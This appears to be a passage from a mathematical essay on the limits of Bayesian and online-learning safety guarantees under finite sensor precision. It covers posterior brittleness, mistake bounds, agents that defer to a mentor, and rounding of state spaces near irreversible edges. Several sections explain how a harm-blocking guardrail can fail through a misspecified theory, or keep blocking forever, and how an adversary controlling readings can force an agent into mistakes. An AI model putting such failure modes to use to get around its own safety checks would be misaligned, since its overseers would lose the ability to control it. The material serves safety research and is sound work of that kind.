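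An example with one reading near ½, on a scale from 0 to 1, shows how a small change to a model can greatly change the posterior. In the original model, readings tend to be larger when a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, is larger. The prior for θ is uniform, and the posterior mean is ½. The perturbed model multiplies the density in a narrow band around ½ by 10⁻⁹, except when θ is at least 0.999. The total variation distance between the two models is at most a constant times the width of the band, so it is small when the band is narrow enough. But if the interval known to contain the reading fits inside the band, the values of θ above 0.999 become more than a thousand times as probable as all the others together, and the posterior mean is close to 1. If the exception is instead for θ at most 0.001, the posterior mean is close to 0.

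### Objections to brittleness

The gap looks contrived because someone has to place it exactly where the reading will fall. Owhadi and colleagues reply that sensitivity analysis always involves searching for the worst prior given the data, so rejecting their example for that reason would mean rejecting the whole method. They concede that the range of posterior values is not the only measure of robustness, and that one could instead measure how often two posteriors differ when the data are random.

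By that measure, a single reading is safe. Suppose the designer's error is fixed before the robot takes a reading and changes no event's probability by more than ε under any hypothesis. Then the joint distribution of hypothesis and reading changes by at most ε, and so does the distribution of the reading. So the posterior probability of any set of hypotheses changes by at most 2ε on average, at every resolution. With ε = 0.001, the chance of getting a reading for which the error changes that posterior probability by more than 0.1 is at most 2%.

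But for n independent readings the bound grows to 2nε, so it is uninformative after 500 readings. The bound also doesn't apply if someone else can choose what the robot sees. An attacker who knows the model could look for a reading where the model is wrong and then produce it.

Critics can also object that total variation and Prokhorov distance are too permissive. Two distributions that are close in either sense can still assign a rare event probabilities that differ by a factor of a billion, and Bayes' rule depends on such ratios. If the designer knows every density to within 1% of its value, one reading can distort the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of at most 1.01², at any resolution. Over a thousand readings, the distortion can grow to a factor of about 400 million, but evidence accumulates too, so 1% errors matter only between hypotheses with almost equal forecasts. It is harder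 to establish that the densities are this accurate. Ten thousand test readings will probably not reveal an error that affects only one reading in a million.

Limiting the ratios also limits what the robot can learn. In another example by Owhadi and colleagues, a statistician estimates the chance that a reading exceeds ¾. The prior fixes only the average of the mean, at ⅜, so the highest possible estimate before seeing the data is ½. If every model gives the data the same probability, the highest estimate remains ½, but the statistician learns nothing. If the probability each model gives the data may differ from a reference distribution's by a factor of up to 2, the highest estimate rises to 0.8 as δ goes to zero, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. If the factor applies to each reading separately, it compounds, so a factor of 1.1 gives a highest estimate of 0.55 after one reading and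 0.87 after ten.

How precise a sensor has to be before brittleness appears depends on how much of the prior is fixed. Owhadi and colleagues quote a bound from *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) for their problem of estimating the mean of a distribution on [0,1]. If the statistician chooses a uniform prior for the first k moments and leaves the rest open, the highest posterior mean is at least

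1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

For this bound to reach 0.9, a sensor needs about 19 bits if k = 1, 34 bits if k = 2 and 144 bits if k = 10. No instrument delivers 144 meaningful bits. The posterior may become brittle with fewer bits, since the formula only gives a resolution at which brittleness is certain. Still, the example suggests that at any fixed resolution a designer can reduce brittleness by fixing more of the prior. Owhadi and colleagues also suggest using coarser models when information is limited.

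### Conditioning on approximate data

In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) condition on the model having produced data with a distribution similar to that of the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data, as in ordinary updating. They call the result a coarsened posterior.

Suppose a statistician wants to know whether an experiment succeeds with probability exactly ½. The prior gives this hypothesis a probability of ½ and spreads the rest uniformly over all other success rates. The true rate is ½, but recording errors raise the observed rate to 0.51. After 100,000 trials, the ordinary posterior probability of the correct hypothesis is about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

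Miller and Dunson instead condition on the relative entropy between the observed frequencies and the model's frequencies being below a tolerance. The tolerance is itself random, with an exponential distribution. To allow for errors of about 0.02 in the success rate, they set its mean to 2 × 0.02², or 1/1250. The coarsened posterior is then approximately the result of raising the likelihood of n trials to the power

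ζ = 1/(1 + n/1250).

The n trials count as nζ trials, never more than 1,250. After 100,000 trials, the correct hypothesis has a coarsened posterior probability of about 0.96. If the observed rate is instead 0.56, too far from ½ for the tolerance to explain, the same hypothesis has a probability of about 0.004. So the method can still reject a hypothesis that is clearly wrong.

Because of this protection, the coarsened posterior never becomes certain, however much data there is, and it is too spread out if the model is more accurate than the statistician feared. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, also object that choosing the tolerance can take dozens of runs of a sampling algorithm. They add that coarsening has no formal guarantee of correctness and that it failed in a simple case they tried.

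Raising the likelihood to a power does not remove the gap in the brittleness example either. It reduces errors that build up over many readings, but for a single reading the power ζ is 0.999, and a likelihood of zero stays zero at any power. Using a different distance does work. The robot can condition on the model's reading being within r of the observed one, and if r is much wider than the gap, the gap hardly affects the probability of that event. In the table, this amounts to treating a 10-bit sensor as a 4-bit one, which narrows the possible posteriors from the whole range to between 0.49 and 0.51. With many readings, such a likelihood is hard to compute for a general distance between distributions, but *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) offers a way to maximize it approximately for total variation.

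### Agents whose safety depends on a posterior

Bengio and colleagues designed a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently probable theory predicts harm. Its guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list of theories it considers. Suppose the list contains only an approximation of the true theory, which wrongly assigns zero probability to some readings that occur once in a million readings. The first such reading reduces the approximation's posterior weight to zero. At ten independent readings a second, the chance that this happens within a day is 58%. After that, the guardrail has to rely on other theories, which may fail to predict harm.

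A coarse sensor gives some protection against theories that wrongly exclude a possible reading. If an 8-bit sensor's readings are all about equally likely, excluding one of them is an error of 0.4%, which testing would soon reveal. But a theory can also be wrong about sequences of readings. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences of three 8-bit readings, so a theory with an error of one in a million can exclude several of them.

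The guardrail could instead use coarsened weights, which are computed by raising the likelihoods to a power ζ between 0 and 1. This does not weaken the guarantee if the true theory is on the list. Let w be the true theory's prior weight and W its ordinary posterior weight. Because t^ζ is concave, the coarsened weight is at least w^(1−ζ)W^ζ, which lies between w and W. With probability at least 99%, W never falls below w/100, and in that case the coarsened weight doesn't either.

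Limiting how much the data count can make the guardrail more cautious, perhaps permanently. When the data never count for more than 1,250 readings and the guardrail's threshold is 10⁻⁸, a false theory with about the same prior weight as the truth stays above the threshold forever if its relative entropy from the truth is below about 0.015 per reading. For a bumper whose true chance of contact is ½, this includes every such theory that gets the chance wrong by less than about 0.085. If one of these theories predicts that an action is harmful, the guardrail keeps blocking the action, however long the robot observes.

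## Infinite hypothesis classes and agents that ask for help

The safety theorems for Bayesian agents assume a countable hypothesis class, but even a simple safety rule can belong to an uncountable one. Suppose a robot's readings are dangerous above an unknown threshold and safe otherwise. If readings range over [0,1], there are uncountably many possible thresholds, and an adversary who chooses the readings can make the robot misjudge every reading.

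### An adversary that bisects

At each step the robot sees a reading, predicts whether it is dangerous and then learns the right answer. The adversary starts with ½. If the robot calls it safe, the adversary declares it dangerous, which puts the threshold below ½, and shows ¼ next. If the robot calls ½ dangerous, the adversary declares it safe and shows ¾. Each step halves the interval of possible thresholds, so after any number of steps some threshold still agrees with all the answers, and the robot has been wrong every time. If the adversary also trims a little from both ends of the interval at each step, a single threshold fits even an infinite sequence of answers.

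The bisection has to stop on a sensor with b bits, because there are only 2ᵇ readings and 2ᵇ + 1 thresholds, counting the ones that make every reading safe or every reading dangerous. Suppose the robot classifies each new reading by majority vote among the thresholds that fit the answers so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of those thresholds, so the robot makes at most b mistakes. With a 16-bit sensor, that is at most 16 mistakes, while a robot that learns about each reading separately may make 65,536.

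The adversary can also force b mistakes, so b is the *Littlestone dimension* of the class of thresholds on this grid. The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the most mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some rule in the class is always right. The adversary's plan forms a tree, with a reading at each node and a branch for each answer. The plan works against every deterministic learner if each path of answers from top to bottom fits some rule in the class. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that meets this condition, or infinite if such trees exist at every depth.

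Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that a learner can always keep its mistakes to at most this number. For each reading, the learner divides the remaining rules into those that label it "safe" and those that label it "dangerous", then predicts the label from the group with the larger dimension. If the remaining rules have dimension d, the two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the current reading would give a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

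Thresholds on [0,1] have infinite Littlestone dimension. Randomized guessing does not help the robot, because the adversary can choose the answers by tossing a coin and some threshold will still fit all of them. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) includes the general result that an adversary can force any learner to have a regret of T/2 over T steps if the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Thresholds on the pulse counter also have infinite dimension, since the counter contains grids of every size, but the failure is milder. The robot can give each whole-number threshold a prior weight and predict by weighted vote. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so if the true threshold has prior weight 2⁻ᵏ, the robot makes at most k mistakes. This number is finite for every threshold, though no single bound covers them all. On [0,1], the same method works for any countable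 list of thresholds, such as the fractions. For the whole continuum, every deterministic robot has some threshold on which it can be wrong forever.

### What rounding cannot do

Rounding works well for thresholds because each bit adds only one mistake. Some other simple rules add almost as few. If the dangerous readings form a band between two unknown limits, the robot must find both. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives an exact formula for the Littlestone dimension in this case, which is 14 for an 8-bit sensor and 30 for a 16-bit sensor. With up to j separate bands, doubling the number of possible readings adds exactly 2j mistakes once the grid is fine enough, one for each boundary.

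If any set of readings could be the dangerous one, the adversary can show every reading once and contradict the robot each time. The robot then makes as many mistakes as there are distinct readings. A camera with 64 × 64 pixels of 8 bits each has 2^32,768 possible images, a number with 9,865 digits. The mistake bound for this camera is correct and finite, but no robot could run long enough to reach it.

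With the same camera at the same resolution, learning becomes easy if the class of rules is more restricted. Suppose an image is dangerous exactly when its total brightness exceeds an unknown threshold. The total can take 1,044,481 values, so the robot makes at most 19 mistakes.

For thresholds, the finite guarantee is not uniform in the resolution, but it weakens so slowly as precision increases that people who argue from finite precision can reasonably ignore the problem. They can't ignore it for arbitrary rules, because the bound doubles with each bit.

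### An adversary with imperfect aim

The bisecting adversary needs very precise control over the readings. After 20 steps, the interval of possible thresholds is about a millionth of the range, and a reading outside it no longer causes a mistake. A *smoothed adversary* lacks this control. It chooses a distribution of readings at each step, and the distribution must not be too concentrated. Formally, a distribution D is σ-smooth if

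D(A) ≤ U(A)/σ

for every measurable set A of readings, where U is the uniform distribution and σ is between 0 and 1. If σ is 1, every reading is uniformly distributed. As σ approaches 0, the adversary regains full control. For a fixed σ, these distributions form a credal set, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*.

Suppose an adversary can place an obstacle anywhere in a four-metre range, but the sensor adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Away from the ends of the range, the density of the reading is at most about 160 times the uniform density, so σ is about 1/160. The chance that the reading lands in the interval left after 20 bisections is then at most about 1 in 6,500.

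Against a smoothed adversary, the relevant measure of a class is its *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*. This is the largest n for which rules in the class can give some set of n readings all 2ⁿ combinations of answers. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can make a single reading safe or dangerous, but no threshold makes a lower reading dangerous and a higher one safe. Bands have VC dimension 2, and the class of arbitrary rules on [0,1] has infinite VC dimension.

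A finite VC dimension is enough because a finite list of rules can then stand in for the whole class. For thresholds, take T evenly spaced ones, where T is the number of steps. Under the uniform distribution, the nearest threshold on the list disagrees with the true one with probability at most 1/T. Under a σ-smooth distribution this probability is at most 1/(σT), so over T steps the two disagree at most 1/σ times on average. The robot can therefore learn from the list by weighted voting as if it were nearly correct. For a class of VC dimension d, a list of at most (41/ε)ᵈ rules contains one within ε of every rule in the class. The logarithm of its length determines the cost of voting, and the expected number of mistakes is at most a constant times

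d log T + 1/σ.

This bound does not get worse as the sensor's bins get narrower, as long as the noise is wider than the bins. Without noise, an adversary can choose a single bin of a 16-bit sensor every time. That makes σ equal to 1/65,536, and the bound becomes far worse than the Littlestone dimension's bound of 16 mistakes.

Sensor noise justifies the smoothness assumption only if the noise has a bounded density and is fresh at every step, so that the adversary cannot anticipate it. An attacker who replaces the digital output after the sensor has added its noise can still choose the exact reading the agent receives. A sensor that reports everything beyond its range as "no echo" gives positive probability to a single reading, but this can be handled by replacing U with a distribution that also gives "no echo" positive probability.

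The argument works when the right answer depends on the reading itself, for example because a human supervisor decides from the same display. If danger depends instead on the true distance, two identical noisy readings near the threshold can require different answers, so no rule based on readings is always right.

σ can also shrink as the number of measurements grows. If noise spreads each of the camera's 4,096 pixel values independently over a tenth of its range, σ can be as small as 10^−4,096, and the bound is useless.

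### Asking instead of guessing

A robot that may make up to 16 mistakes is not safe if the first one sends it down a staircase. It could instead ask a human whenever the possible thresholds disagree about a reading. It then never makes a mistake, but it may ask very often. If an adversary shows the readings of a 16-bit sensor in increasing order and all of them are safe, the robot asks 65,536 times.

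The same robot rarely asks for help if its readings are drawn independently from a fixed continuous distribution. At step t, it has to ask only if the new reading is closer to the threshold than all earlier readings on the same side. By symmetry, the probability of this is at most 2/t. Over a million steps, the robot asks about 28 times on average.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) develops a similar way of asking for help in environments with traps. The agent can act itself or delegate the action to an advisor, and it sees what the advisor did. There are finitely many states and actions, and N hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

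The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible, and it delegates to the advisor if at least one of them implies that the advisor would never take that action in that state. Otherwise, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still among them, because the advisor avoids traps.

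The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a cutoff η. With a uniform prior over N hypotheses, the chance that it ever discards the true one is at most ηN. A lower cutoff makes this error rarer, but an action then has to be acceptable under more hypotheses before the agent takes it without asking the advisor. Kosoy lets the cutoff shrink like (1 − γ)^¼ as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The regret then shrinks at the same rate, and the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^−¼. Regret compares the agent with the best policy for the environment, so an agent with a mediocre but safe advisor can end up performing much better than the advisor.

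Kosoy's regret bound also grows roughly like N^1.5, so the time horizon 1/(1 − γ) must grow like N⁶ to keep the bound constant. If the robot has one hypothesis for each threshold, moving from an 8-bit to a 16-bit sensor multiplies that horizon by more than 10¹⁴. The theorem gives no guarantee for a continuum of thresholds.

### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) handles continuous inputs by replacing the list of hypotheses with an assumption about distance. In each of T steps, the agent sees an input, such as a reading or a vector of readings, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action the mentor's policy takes. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all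 T steps. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred.

Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as T grows. Ordinary online learning requires only that the average regret per step go to zero. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step would have low average regret, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps would be less than 1 in 20,000.

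The distance assumption is called *local generalization*. Suppose the agent is at input x and copies what the mentor would do at another input x′. The assumption is that the payoff then differs from that of the mentor's own action at x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If the mentor is optimal, the assumption holds if the payoff of each action changes gradually with the input. It fails at the perfectly sharp edge of a staircase, where two inputs a millimetre apart need different actions and the wrong one is fatal. Rounding can hide such an edge by putting both sides in the same bin.

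Local generalization alone does not make safe learning possible. The proof divides [0,1] into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is largest in the middle of the section and zero at both ends. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so an agent that asks for help in one section learns nothing about the others.

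With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 100 questions and L = 1, the agent has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. Each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about half a million of them, so its probability of surviving is about 4 in a million. The mentor survives with certainty. This result depends on having neither too few sections nor too many. With 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each, and with a million, the risks are so small that even an agent that is always wrong survives with a probability of at least 60%. Plaut and colleagues choose a number between the number of questions and the number of steps, T, to show that the worst-case regret of any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps approaches 1.

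The inputs in this proof are independent and uniformly distributed, so smoothing does not help. The difficulty comes from the class of possible mentor policies, whose VC dimension equals the number of sections.

A finite VC dimension is not enough by itself either. Suppose the mentor brakes only in one short band, hidden in one of the 10,000 sections, and any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. An agent that asks 100 questions has at most a 1% chance of finding the band, and about 100 of the million inputs fall inside it. If the agent hasn't found the band and never brakes, it dies there. If it brakes in some unexplored section, it has almost certainly picked the wrong one. Bands have VC dimension 2, but an answer about a band may reveal the mentor's action only at the reading the agent asked about. With thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, the robot from the previous example needs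 only about 28 questions, because each answer also reveals the mentor's action at every reading on one side.

Plaut and colleagues assume that local generalization holds and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class. They prove that learning is possible if the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth, or if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, even when an adversary chooses the inputs. The algorithm uses a form of weighted voting over a finite list of policies and asks the mentor at random steps to update the weights. It also asks whenever the mentor has never shown the proposed action at an input within a chosen distance of the current one.

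Voting limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk from each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with one-dimensional inputs makes about T^⅓ mistakes, each with a risk of at most about T^−⅔, so the total added risk is about T^−⅓. For inputs with n coordinates, the total added risk is about T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

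These rates depend heavily on n but not on the sensor's resolution. Reducing the factor T^(−1/(2n+1)) to 0.1 takes 1,000 steps if n = 1, 10^21 steps if n = 10, and 10^8,193 steps if n = 4,096, the number of pixels in the small camera. The agent only needs to compute distances to earlier inputs, not the coordinates themselves, so in practice the guarantee requires a measure of similarity that depends on few features.

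### Bisection when small errors are cheap

The bisecting adversary succeeds because every mistake counts the same. Under local generalization, mistakes close to the threshold have little effect. Plaut and colleagues use this in a separate algorithm for one-dimensional inputs, which handles thresholds on [0,1] even when the adversary can choose each input exactly. Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no algorithm can bound the number of mistakes in the ordinary sense, but this one bounds the total risk.

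The algorithm starts with bins of length 1/g, where g is a number that depends on T. It asks once in each bin and repeats the mentor's action for later inputs there. After T/g uses of a bin, it splits the bin in half and asks again in each half. If an adversary keeps choosing inputs near the threshold, the bins there become narrower and each mistake adds less risk. If the mentor's action changes at most K − 1 times along [0,1], the added risk of catastrophe is at most 2LKT/g², and the agent asks at most 5g times.

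For a threshold, K = 2. With a million steps, L = 1 and g = T^¾ (about 32,000), the added risk is at most 0.4% and the agent asks for help on at most 16% of the steps. The bound on the added risk is higher when the danger rises more steeply: if driving goes from perfectly safe to certainly fatal over 10 cm of a four-metre range, L is 40 and the bound is 16%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 256 million steps.

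So the infinite Littlestone dimension of thresholds prevents safe learning from exact readings only if mistakes remain very harmful right up to the threshold. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every class with finite VC dimension can be learned against an adversary that can choose inputs with unlimited precision.

### Rewards and irreversible steps

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that also collect reward and whose actions determine what they see next. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, with each acting in a separate run from the same start. If the agent falls down the staircase at the first time step and the mentor does not, the agent loses reward at every later time step too.

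The proof treats any departure from the mentor's path as a catastrophe. Suppose the agent copies the action the mentor would take in another state at distance r. Local generalization now requires that copying this action alter the probability of any event at the next step by at most Lr. By the earlier argument about catastrophe, the sum of these changes over the whole run is small. The distribution of the agent's state is therefore close to that of the mentor's state at every step, and the total loss of reward is at most about T times the sum. Both the regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is T^¾ for one coordinate. The average loss per step goes to zero, though very slowly if n is large.

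Plaut and colleagues assume that the set of states is countable "for mathematical convenience" and see no fundamental obstacle to continuous spaces. Their bound does not contain the number of states. They contrast it with Kosoy's bound, which they describe as linear in the number of states, although Kosoy states that bound in terms of the number of hypotheses.

The smoothness condition is harder to justify here than for a single reading. The theorem assumes that the agent observes its state exactly, so the randomness has to come from the motion itself rather than from sensor noise. A robot that lies still at the bottom of a staircase stays in one state with certainty. Smoothness then requires the reference distribution to give that state a probability of at least σ, which is possible for at most 1/σ such states. If the robot can come to rest at any point of a continuum, we have to rely on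 a finite Littlestone dimension instead.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. In the mentor results, n is the number of input coordinates and c is any number between ½ and 1.

| Result | Inputs | Main conditions | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | finite | finitely many hypotheses, advisor avoids traps | (1 − γ)^¼, normalized | (1 − γ)^−¼ |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024), general | continuous | finite VC dimension and smooth inputs, or finite Littlestone dimension; local generalization | T^(−1/(2n+1)), added risk | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
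| Plaut and colleagues (2024), one coordinate | continuous, any order | few changes of action; local generalization | T^(1−2c), added risk | T^c |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | countable, extension to continuous expected | as in the general result of 2024 | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), total reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

A Bayesian agent does not need distances between inputs if its prior covers the truth. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that has a universal prior and returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes optimization risky. Its regret relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, and its own optimizing policy does not trigger any event with a short enough description before a mentor has triggered that event.

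### Caution without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain for a guaranteed reward of zero. If it acts, its reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Inputs are vectors of real numbers, and the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. At first, the agent knows only that acting is beneficial at the origin, where inputs are most familiar.

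The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the origin and stops acting where the evidence already shows harm. The region grows with the time horizon. If the inputs are independent draws from any fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero, although the bound on regret gets exponentially worse with the number of coordinates. Some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret if the average distance of the inputs from the origin is infinite. If every input's distance from the origin equals the number of steps, no agent, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero, because it cannot test whether acting is beneficial without risking a huge loss.

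Both impossibility results require an unbounded range, so they don't apply on [0,1] but can apply to the pulse counter, however coarse its units. Suppose acting at a count of m earns 1 − m, and the probability of a count of m or more is 1/√(m + 1). Acting on the first step then has infinite expected regret. If the counter stops at its highest reading, the expected regret is finite, at about 29 for an 8-bit counter and 131,000 for a 32-bit one.

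## Rounding a continuous world that contains irreversible steps

A designer can make many finite theorems apply to a continuous world by dividing it into bins and treating each bin as one state of a finite model. If the world changes smoothly, the loss from this approximation goes to zero as the bins get narrower. The world does not change smoothly near the edge of a staircase, because two positions in the same bin can have opposite outcomes.

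### When narrower bins are enough

In a *Markov decision process*, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2015), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes*, turn a continuous Markov decision process into a finite one. They choose a grid so fine that every state lies within 1/n of a grid point, and assign each state to the bin of its nearest grid point. For each bin and action, they average the rewards and transition probabilities over the states in the bin. They then compute an optimal policy for the finite process and use the action it chooses for each bin in every state in that bin.

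As the grid gets finer, the total reward of this policy approaches the optimum uniformly over all starting states. The theorem assumes that the states and actions form compact sets, that rewards are bounded and continuous, and that the transition probabilities are *weakly continuous*, meaning that if a sequence of state-action pairs converges, so does the expected value of every bounded continuous function of the next state. The optimal value V in the Bellman equation is then continuous. Because the set of states is compact, V varies by less than any chosen ε within each bin once the bins are narrow enough. Averaging over a bin therefore changes the equation only slightly, and discounting keeps the errors from building up without limit.

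Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021), in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*, give an explicit bound. Suppose the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance. Suppose also that the distributions of the next state from two different states are at most M times as far apart as the states themselves. Here the distance between two distributions is the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one into the other. If γM < 1 and the bins have width δ, the rounded policy loses at most

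2Kδ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γM)],

with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A small difference in position can grow by a factor of M at each step, while the weight of later rewards shrinks by a factor of γ, which is why the bound requires γM < 1.

If a robot's actions only shift its position, M is 1. With K = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 200δ, so keeping it to 1% or less takes 20,000 bins on a track of length 1, or 15 bits. With γ = 0.99, it takes 2 million bins, or 21 bits. The same formula bounds the loss at every resolution.

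In d dimensions, the loss with n bins is of order n^(−1/d), and Saldi and colleagues show that this rate cannot be improved in general. In their example, an agent has to name its own position. A policy that is constant on each of n bins can give at most n different answers, and information theory limits how closely n answers can match a position that has a probability density. Reducing the loss by a factor of ten takes ten times as many bins in one dimension and a thousand times as many in three.

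The rounding loss can also vanish in an unbounded world. *Reinforcement Learning for Discounted and Ergodic Control of Diffusion Processes* (2026) proves this without assuming a compact state space for controlled diffusions, which are processes that random noise moves continuously. In *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*, Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025) add a rate for processes that tend to return towards the origin. If this tendency keeps the average of the mth power of the distance from the origin bounded, and the transition probabilities are smooth enough, the error with n bins is of order n^(−(1−1/m)/d). On an endless track with m = 2, a tenfold smaller error requires 100 times as many bins, compared with ten times as many on a bounded track, because some bins have to cover distant positions.

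### An edge inside a bin

Suppose a robot on [0,1] can move 0.05 forward or back, or stop. If it reaches 0.97 or beyond, it falls down a staircase and cannot return. Moving forward is safe if the robot is below 0.92, but makes it fall if it is at 0.92 or beyond. The outcome jumps at 0.92, so the transition probabilities are not weakly continuous and none of the theorems above applies.

Suppose the robot's sensor has bins of width 0.1, and the robot starts at a random point in the first 0.05 of the track. After 18 forward steps, it is between 0.90 and 0.95, which is in the last bin. Another step is safe from 0.90, since it ends at 0.95, but fatal from 0.94, since it ends at 0.99. The overall risk of falling is 60%. If the robot survives, it is between 0.95 and 0.97. The sensor still shows the last bin, but the next forward step is certain to be fatal. The same action at the same reading therefore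 has a risk of 60% the first time and 100% the second, so the rounded process is not Markov. Kara and colleagues point out that rounding generally has this effect, because a bin gives only partial information about the state.

Suppose the robot's hypothesis class contains every Markov decision process whose states are the ten bins and "fallen". Each of these models gives "forward" in the last bin a single probability of falling, so none of them is true and the problem is no longer realizable. The model that fits best depends on how the robot collects its data:

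- If the robot always continues until it falls, it takes 1.4 forward steps in the last bin on average, one of them fatal, and the best estimate of the risk is 71%.
- If it never takes more than one forward step there, the best estimate is 60%.
- If it always starts at exactly 0 and backs up after each forward step in the last bin, it moves between 0.90 and 0.95 without ever falling, and the best estimate is 0%. A robot that plans with this model may take a second forward step and fall.

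Biçer and colleagues describe a difference between planning and learning that explains these estimates. A planner who knows the process can choose how to weight the positions in a bin, but a learner's weights depend on how often its exploration visits each position in the long run. If exploration includes forward steps near the edge, the robot eventually falls and stays at the bottom of the stairs, so in the long run the data give no weight to the bins near the edge. Kara and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each bin from experience, converges to the solution of a finite model if the learner tries every action in every bin infinitely often. This is impossible in a single run if one of those actions is irreversible.

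Memory does not solve the problem with these bins. By counting its steps, the robot can tell that it is in the first half of the last bin, but it can't tell 0.90 from 0.94, because it would have been at 0.85 or 0.89 one step earlier and at 0.80 or 0.84 the step before that, and each pair always shares a bin. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step at a charging station that begins at 0.95, ½ per step elsewhere and 0 after a fall. With an exact sensor, it drives to the station when it can and otherwise stops, so its long-run reward averages 0.7 per step. With bins of 0.1, it averages 0.4 if it risks the last step and 0.5 if it stops.

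Bins of width 0.01 remove the ambiguity. The critical position, 0.92, is then a boundary between two bins, and each forward step moves every position in a bin to the bin five places ahead. The rounded process is Markov, and the robot earns 0.7 again.

This depends on where the bin boundaries fall as well as on the width of the bins. A sensor with b bits divides the range into 2ᵇ bins, and 0.92 is never a boundary between them. With 8 bits, "forward" is safe in about half of the bin that contains 0.92 and fatal in the rest. A policy that responds only to the current bin either falls from the upper part of that bin or stops unnecessarily in the lower part, so it loses ½ at some positions. This worst-case loss is the same for every b. But the robot is less likely to land in a narrower bin, so the average loss in the example is at most 5δ, which is 0.02 for an 8-bit sensor and less than 0.0001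 for a 16-bit sensor.

Misaligned bins also make memory more useful. With 8 bits, the robot moves 12.8 bins per step, so its readings sometimes advance by 12 and sometimes by 13. If it remembers five successive readings, it can work out its position to within a fifth of a bin.

Noise in the movement can restore continuity. If the length of a forward step has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the risk of falling rises gradually around 0.92, by at most four percentage points per 0.001 of distance. If the rewards are continuous too, the theorem by Saldi and colleagues applies. Kara and colleagues give an explicit bound for processes whose transition probabilities change gradually in total variation distance. If every action has an error of this size, with K = 1 and γ = 0.99, about 1.6 million bins are enough for a loss of at most 1%. If the error is ten times smaller,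 it takes about ten times as many bins. A robot that can stand perfectly still doesn't satisfy the total variation condition, because when it stands still, the distributions of its next position from two nearby points don't overlap.

### When the sensor hides the state

Smooth rewards and transitions are not enough if the sensor shows the state only indirectly. Yüksel and Linder (2010), in *Optimization and Convergence of Observation Channels in Stochastic Control*, construct a counterexample in which states, readings and actions all come from a compact interval. In a version on [0,1], an object is at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an agent guesses its position, with the squared error as its loss. The nth sensor returns 0 if the object is at 0, and 1/n if it is at 1. Each of these sensors reveals the position, so the best guess has a loss of 0. As n grows, the two readings converge, and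 the limiting sensor returns 0 in both cases, so the best guess is ½ and the loss is ¼. If the agent rounds its readings into bins of width δ, starting at 0, both readings fall in the same bin once 1/n is below δ, so no single bin width is fine enough for all these sensors.

Rounding can also make the optimal cost jump when the prior changes slightly, as *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control* (2018) shows. Suppose a sensor reports only whether an object is below ½. If the object is equally likely to be at ½ − 1/n or at 1, the reading reveals its position and the optimal cost is 0. If the positions are instead ½ and 1, the reading is the same for both and the optimal cost is 1/16. The paper proves that, for a single decision, the optimal cost changes continuously with the prior if the sensor meets additional continuity conditions. Adding noise with a smooth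 density before the rounding removes the jump in this example.

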